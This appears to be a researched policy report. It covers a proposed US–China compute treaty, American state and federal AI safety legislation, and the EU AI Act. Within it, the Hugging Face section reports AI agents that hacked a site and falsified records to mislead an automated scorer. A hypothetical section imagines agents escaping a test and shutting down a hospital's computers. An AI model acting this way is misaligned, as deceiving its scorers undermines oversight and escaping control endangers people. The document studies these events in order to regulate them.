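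### What an unregistered group of chips could do

The largest group that could stay off the register is 16 H100s. Each can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that speeds up training. The authors assume a utilization of 50%, meaning that the chips average half their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Together the chips would perform:

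16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that speed the group would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The earlier calculation for the Sanders–Casar threshold assumed a slower 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. At that rate, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five years.

The limit on further training of old models gives less protection. Sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, and anyone can download many of the old models. Someone with half a million dollars could therefore break this limit with chips that never had to be registered.

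Larger groups are faster, so inspectors would have to find them sooner. The table's last column gives the paper's timetable, counted from the day the treaty takes effect.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
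| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Below the top row, each deadline falls shortly before the end of a forbidden run started on the first day, leaving very little room for delay. The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to register every covered group, including those with just over 16 chips.

### Research, inspections and whistleblowers

Limiting compute would not stop progress if researchers kept finding ways to do more with it. Article VIII therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would class each kind of restricted research as prohibited or as controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery,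 could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

Each country would need an agency to enforce these rules. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside organisations that had previously done AI research. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

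If a country had credible information about a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But both members of the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The procedure is modelled on a stricter one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in that convention's first 25 years. A veto would at least give the other side some information, and both governments would still have their satellites and spies.

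Whistleblowers matter more under these conditions. Article X would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation against informants and their families, and require the parties to offer them asylum. An engineer on a secret government project would still have to get out of the country before receiving asylum. Punishing the engineer would also violate the treaty, but that might not do much to deter a government already hiding a training run.

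### States that refuse

Countries outside the treaty would lose access to new AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties could impose sanctions and visa bans or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII would let them sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Any party could act on credible evidence without the council's prior approval, but the council would review the action afterwards. The other parties would promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression.

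A party could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its covered chips and chipmaking equipment. Afterwards it would be subject to the same measures as any other non-party.

The legal basis for attacking a state that has not signed the treaty is weak. Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. The treaty interprets that right more broadly, and a state that never signed would not have consented to that interpretation.

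Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would risk nuclear war, so neither government could count on the other to carry out the threat. The penalty *F* from the two-company example could be enormous for a small country, but for the United States and China, the two most important parties, it would probably amount to sanctions and the collapse of the agreement.

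### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The most obvious objection is that a government could train a model in secret. Scher and colleagues think a large site would be hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Satellites become unreliable for sites with about 1,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues don't count on them at all for sites with 100. Inspectors would then depend on sales records, interviews, informants and investigations of smuggling. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025, so the sales records are incomplete.

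Some other plans would monitor only newly made chips, on the grounds that these will soon far outnumber the old ones. In the version of their paper presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are right if the unmonitored chips are enough to train a dangerous AI, but the number needed keeps changing.

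On past trends, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the limit on unregistered groups had to fall at the same rate, it would drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and the authors consider it wrong to monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps. The authors cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

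The proposed treaty would restrict research, and the restrictions would have to be extremely effective because the halt could last for decades. To keep the limit above a single H100 for 29 years, enforcers would have to hold improvement to about 10% a year, a small fraction of the past rate. Nobody has shown that a law could achieve this.

### The policing of research and the power of the enforcer

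Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a halt cannot work without it, because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute. They hope the restrictions will have little effect outside AI. They cite precedents, including American controls on cryptography, which treated some techniques as munitions until 1996. That case supports their critics at least as well, because strong encryption spread around the world anyway. A method that fits in a few pages of code is easy to copy. A new training method would be just as easy to copy, although using it at scale would still take chips.

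The plan also assumes that people do the AI research. The authors warned that once AI could do much of the work, limiting training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to police how existing models were used, which is more intrusive and might become impossible. As of August 2025, they did not think models had clearly reached that point. If Amodei is right that AI research by AI is the main reason progress has been faster since the summer of 2026, the treaty already needs much tighter controls on running models than the draft contains.

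Another objection is that the treaty would create the kind of power it is meant to prevent. Governments would keep lists of AI researchers, control the main computing facilities and read private training data. The treaty's proponents accept that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology in history under the control of one to ten people. They propose to limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly, publishing how officials use them and having several countries share control.

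Their reply would persuade only people who already expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting surveillance now to prevent something that may never happen. The draft would also let the United States and China change every other party's obligations without its consent, because amendments take effect when the Executive Council agrees to them. A country that objected could leave only by giving up its AI chips.

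China would also have reasons to object. Sales of chipmaking equipment between parties would need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States could block China from buying the most advanced machines. Article VIII would restrict the research that China needs to build its own machines. In return, China could buy finished AI chips much more freely than American export controls now allow, and the United States would give up its lead in AI.

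### Nuclear and biological precedents

The history of arms control suggests that rival powers might accept inspections this intrusive, though people often argue that they never would. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to 13 years of inspections, and they could post inspectors permanently outside certain missile factories. Under the 1991 START treaty, each agreed to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The IAEA now monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras. Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that their mechanisms are feasible, but don't guarantee that the mechanisms would work for AI.

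Chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and hard to make. But the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, while the IAEA has for decades used the same estimate of what a country would need for one nuclear weapon, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Inspectors can also measure uranium directly, whereas a chip looks the same whether it is used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

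Biological weapons are closer to AI in this respect because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans all such weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its size mainly from scientists who defected from 1989 onwards. This history supports the proposal's emphasis on inspections and on asylum for informants, but it also shows that a big state project can stay hidden for more than a decade.

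States have given up dangerous technologies before. Sweden abandoned plans for a nuclear bomb in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely, which is the closest precedent for banning something that does not yet exist. In most of these cases the technology had limited military value or the country had another way to protect itself. Richard Nixon's advisers, for example, saw little use for germ weapons in a country with a nuclear arsenal. Advanced AI promises enormous economic and military benefits that nothing else offers, so these precedents are less encouraging than their number suggests.

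If governments came to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, not even its owner, they would see no military value in it to give up, and the situation would become the stag hunt described earlier. The authors are counting on this change of mind. They wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

A treaty might also take too long. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three a year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time.

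### Speeches at the United Nations and China's reply

On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. On the Monday, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese original, reported in Cao and Wu's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), is slightly milder. It refers to spreading "various threat narratives", which could include talk of China as a threat as well as AI.

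On the Tuesday Guo gave a fuller and more conciliatory answer. He said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reported that Chinese authorities had just published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends countermeasures. Guo did not say whether China would slow its AI development. He named the UN as the main channel for governing AI, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty run by two countries. Working through the UN also commits China to very little, because the General Assembly cannot bind its members and China has a veto in the Security Council.

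The General Assembly's annual debate opened a week later. Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to create the conditions for "the responsible pacing of AI" and called for a ban on killer robots. He had a new report from the UN's scientific panel on AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the panel found a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The panel had drawn its evidence from the Hugging Face incident. Less than an hour after Guterres spoke, Trump gave a speech against a "globalist scheme". The Security Council scheduled its own session on AI for the next day. Guterres can put a subject on the world's agenda, but his office has no power over developers, and his speech included no numerical limit or deadline.

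### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit. The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh of the eight items on China's list.

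Both governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange is due in November 2026 according to the Chinese text and "by November" according to the American text; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Neither passage defines an incident, names the officials who would answer a call or requires either side to report anything. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

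The governments used different names for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. If Washington uses "super intelligence" for all AI, negotiators will need another term for whatever a treaty like MIRI's would ban.

A channel of this kind could still be useful. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Washington would first have to know what had happened. OpenAI did not trace the July attack to its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, so before then an American official could not have told Beijing whose agents they were. The channel will therefore work only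 as well as each country's rules for making companies detect and report incidents.

Scher and colleagues recommended an AI hotline as a first step, so the September agreement is compatible with their plan. They also sketched a six-stage path to the full treaty. In the first stage, the two leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and both countries would begin tracking chips. The second includes secure channels between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Limits on training would take effect only in the fourth. In September the two governments agreed to a channel and talks, but to none of the other measures listed here.

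Small agreements between governments have led to larger ones before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had been negotiating the test ban since 1958, and by 1963 both wanted it, whereas Trump had just rejected international control of AI.

China has not refused a slowdown outright. On 8 December a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China agreed to a coordinated slowdown, after Amodei had said the industry should not stop without a global agreement that included China. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not answer yes or no, according to Zhang (2026), in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*. She repeated that countries should improve their safeguards against loss of control, and said China supported detailed talks and practical cooperation on AI safety at the UN and in other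 multilateral forums. In the remarks Zhang reported, she did not mention the new dialogue with Washington.

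## American safety laws: the states and Congress

No international agreement yet limits what an American company may train, so the rules that bind the leading developers come from American law. Congress has passed no AI safety statute. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

### SB 1047 and the veto

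California's legislature first tried a stricter law, SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut down every copy under its control. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

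The state's attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to stop. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download objected that they might be held responsible for what strangers did with modified copies. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that size is a poor guide to danger because a small specialised model could do as much harm as a large one, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, but exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, with the same threshold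 of 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 differs mainly in what it requires of developers. It has no ban on unreasonably risky releases and no shutdown requirement, and relies mostly on disclosure.

### What the three laws require

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first tougher than SB 53, but later changes made the two laws more alike. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final amendment, signed in March 2026, also narrowed the group of companies with the heaviest duties. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, largely follows the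 other two but adds a yearly audit.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Companies with the full duties** | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP; revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
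| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if lives are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists two further differences for New York: a minimum computing cost of $100 million, and a definition of catastrophe that starts at 100 casualties instead of 50. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act contained both, and the March amendment may have removed them.

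The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example, which passed the lower threshold in 29 days, would need about 290 days to pass this one. Because of the revenue test, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could also train a model as powerful as Google's and escape most of the duties, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

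The central duty is to publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks and what it does about them. In California and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

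Each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. It can weaken them later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) calls the California law "very relaxed" for this reason. But employees, investors and courts can hold a company to a published framework, which they could not do when safety plans were internal documents. The laws also protect employees who report dangers, and Connecticut has had similar protections since 1 October 2026.

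Developers must publish a report with each new model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries could prove more useful than the reports, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it, as with the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's framework requirements, so a company with weak safeguards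 could pass by following them. The audit requirement will also take effect late, four months after the end of the 6-to-12-month period in Amodei's warning about swarms of agents.

New York's law could become stricter without another vote. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write its own rules.

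### A serious incident under these laws

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, that some of its AI agents have escaped from a test. The agents have shut down the computers of a hospital in Buffalo, New York, and a patient has died. They are still active, and they run on a model the company already sells in all three states.

Because other patients are in imminent danger, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report to the New York office and to the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois, and until 16 March to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Illinois report need only give the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

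Officials in Illinois must review the report, and can pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. New York's financial regulator can send it to the state's attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois exempts these reports from its freedom of information law, so the public may not see them. The state will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting by January 2029.

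None of the three laws lets a state stop a training run or block a release, and the patient's death would not itself violate any of them. An attorney general could seek a fine only if the company reported late, made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or, in California and New York, broke its own framework. The patient's family could still sue under ordinary law. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has argued that companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" for a damaging cyberattack (quoted in Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

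The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, takes in $1 million every 18 hours, and one with $20 billion takes in that much every 26 minutes. As the penalty *F* in the two-company example, these fines are far too small to outweigh the gains from racing. They would not apply to racing anyway, because no state forbids it.

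In June 2026 the White House blocked the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that it had to use export-control law rather than an AI safety law. Export-control law gives the president a powerful tool when foreign access to a technology threatens national security, but it requires no routine safety review and gives companies no standard to meet in advance.

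### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

The imagined case is easy to classify because someone died. The attack on Hugging Face may fall outside the narrow definition of a "critical safety incident" that all three laws use. Under the wording of the Illinois act, which closely follows California's, there are four possibilities.

An incident counts if death or injury results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's parameters, or from a company losing control of a model. Nobody was hurt in July 2026. An incident also counts if a catastrophic risk causes harm, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. Finally, an incident counts if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

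Only the last category plausibly fits. OpenAI's agents falsified some records to mislead an automated scorer, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But a company's lawyers could argue that a scorer is not a safety control and that small trials did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. If they were right, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident under SB 53. The definition can therefore let a company withhold an incident that is an important warning but injures nobody.

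### Enforcement and the sponsors' appeal

No state appears to have announced a case or imposed a fine under these laws since the incidents of summer 2026. Only California could have done so, because the other two laws were not yet in force. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may be investigating in private.

Campaigners had already asked him to act in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI, told Dispatches that she thought OpenAI was "just testing the law". Her group said the company had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself, since the company has the best claim to know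 what the rule meant.

The laws' sponsors do not think state laws will be enough. On 3 September 2026, Wiener and four legislators from New York and Illinois published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe", meaning one caused by companies building highly capable systems before solving the safety problems. They asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that outsiders could verify. They said this would not replace action by states, Congress or other countries, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

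### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states demand more, or it can set a single standard that states cannot exceed. It can also forbid state rules without replacing them, as Republican leaders tried to do in 2025.

In May of that year, the House narrowly passed a tax and spending bill that would have frozen state AI regulation for ten years, CFO Dive reported. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the freeze to federal broadband grants. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of holding $42 billion "hostage". States would have had to choose between expanding broadband and protecting people from AI.

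Cruz then reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. They shortened the freeze to five years and exempted laws on matters such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, provided those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cantwell replied, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, that the wording was broad enough to override old state laws against automated sales calls. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying it could let large technology companies continue to exploit children and others. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. The vote shows that few senators wanted to be on record defending a freeze that came with no federal rules, but it does not measure support for Cruz's idea, because he also voted to remove the freeze.

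Republican leaders failed again that autumn when they tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so without a new statute from Congress, the department would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. It might argue that California is burdening trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against a California rule on pork, even though most of the affected farms were outside the state.

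Despite the threat, Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following July. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law by then, but thought the Illinois law might be more open to challenge because it requires audits.

In 2026 members of Congress began writing federal rules. A draft from June would have created federally licensed auditors and fines of $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". In July Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe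 models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-September Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would give developers a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December, so the state laws remained in place.

### One national rule or several state rules

Supporters of a single national rule have a practical case. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect decide what people in the other 49 get. Following different definitions and deadlines costs money and may not make anyone safer. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a state emergency office lacks. Cruz complains of a "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws and fears it could slow American companies in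 their race with China.

The three state laws on frontier safety are so far fairly uniform. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "substantially harmonized" and says that they amount to a national standard in practice. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will meet the usual deadline in all three. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the state's House unanimously. The two companies probably would not have supported the bill if they had expected ruinous costs. The objection that state laws form a patchwork has more force against state AI laws in general, which also cover matters such as hiring and chatbots for children.

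To avoid duplication, Illinois also lets a developer declare that it will follow a federal standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least as strict on risk assessment, audits and incident reports. California and New York have a similar rule, but only for incident reports. Congress could therefore create something close to a single national rule without forbidding state laws, by passing a standard at least as strict as the Illinois act.

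The main argument for state action is that Congress has not acted. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Springfield Business Journal reported. States can also test ideas such as compulsory audits before the whole country adopts them. But no state has a regulator with the staff or the authority to judge whether a frontier model is safe. A federal law could create one, which might justify preempting state laws. For people who worry about catastrophe, preemption would be much harder to justify if the federal law offered only disclosure rules no stronger than California's.

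### The bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Brian Schatz of Hawaii co-sponsored it, and Andy Kim of New Jersey spoke in its favour. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the bill's main terms.

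An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set technical standards and security controls that developers had to meet. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

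The 45-day review would have replaced a voluntary arrangement under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, which lets companies offer a model for government cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. Warner's earlier bill, the Secure AI Act, would have made access compulsory, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the bill would not have required approval before a release or forced a company to fix the problems that testers found. The September bill went further because its standards would be enforceable.

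A review before release would still not have covered models that a company used only internally, so the board would have had to address that danger through its security controls. For most incidents, the 30-day deadline was also longer than California's 15 days and New York's three.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Cruz objected. The Senate often uses this procedure for uncontroversial business, but senators also use it to make an opponent object in public. The bill could still take the ordinary route, but it would probably have gone first to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, would then have had to give it floor time, and ending debate usually takes 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so even a united Democratic side would have needed 13 of them.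 The House and the president would also have had to agree. That day, after a lunch at which Trump and AI executives discussed a voluntary accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. The White House released the accord later that afternoon.

Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", presumably to have disputed cases decided outside the department, and he wanted federal standards to deal with state laws. He also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". His complaint about haste was reasonable, because the bill did not yet have a number and Warner was asking the Senate to create a new regulator without amendments. Warner answered that he had pared the bill down as far as possible and that every senator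 he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Schatz asked whether companies preparing for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

Cruz told the Senate that he was working on another bill with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Earlier in September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that theirs was the only one with a chance before 2027. But on the morning of Cruz's objection, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election. If the draft Stan described came from the same talks, Cruz was willing to consider giving the federal government power to block models, and his disagreement with Warner was mainly about who should hold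 that power and what should happen to state laws.

Two days after the objection, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the issue between the election on 3 November and the start of the new Congress. The Senate appears not to have voted on Warner's bill in that period. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will lapse at the end of the current Congress unless it passes first.

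Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the election result could lead to a federal standard. Cruz will lose his committee chair, and Cantwell, who published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, is in line to replace him. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Some Republicans might support a narrower bill. In an article published on the day Cruz objected, for example, Josh Hawley of Missouri called for compulsory testing before release.

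## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places binding duties on frontier AI developers and gives a single regulator the power to enforce them. Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers a year later. Both cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. If binding law can change how these companies behave, the effect should appear first in the EU.

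### Which models the strictest rules cover

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists examples including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

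Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same threshold, while the American state laws use one ten times higher. The bill would make a developer stop work on such a model, whereas the Act requires the developer to notify the Commission and accept extra duties but lets it continue training.

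The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of 60 independent scientists. It can change the threshold too, and will probably have to lower it as training methods improve.

### The developers' duties and the code of practice

Article 55 sets four duties for developers of these models. They must test each model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks of developing, selling and using it. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must protect the model, and the computers that hold it, from attack. The article does not limit how capable a model may be, and a developer needs no licence to release one.

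The detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 itself does not. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

One commitment in the code comes close to a brake. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), companies that sign the code promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it chooses its own safeguards under California's law.

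The duties in Article 55 are compulsory, but signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with those duties, and one that refuses has to show it by other adequate means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral (the leading French developer) and OpenAI all signed. As of May 2026, Meta was still the most prominent company to have refused (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It had argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

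The Commission has said that companies that do not sign the code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission can do

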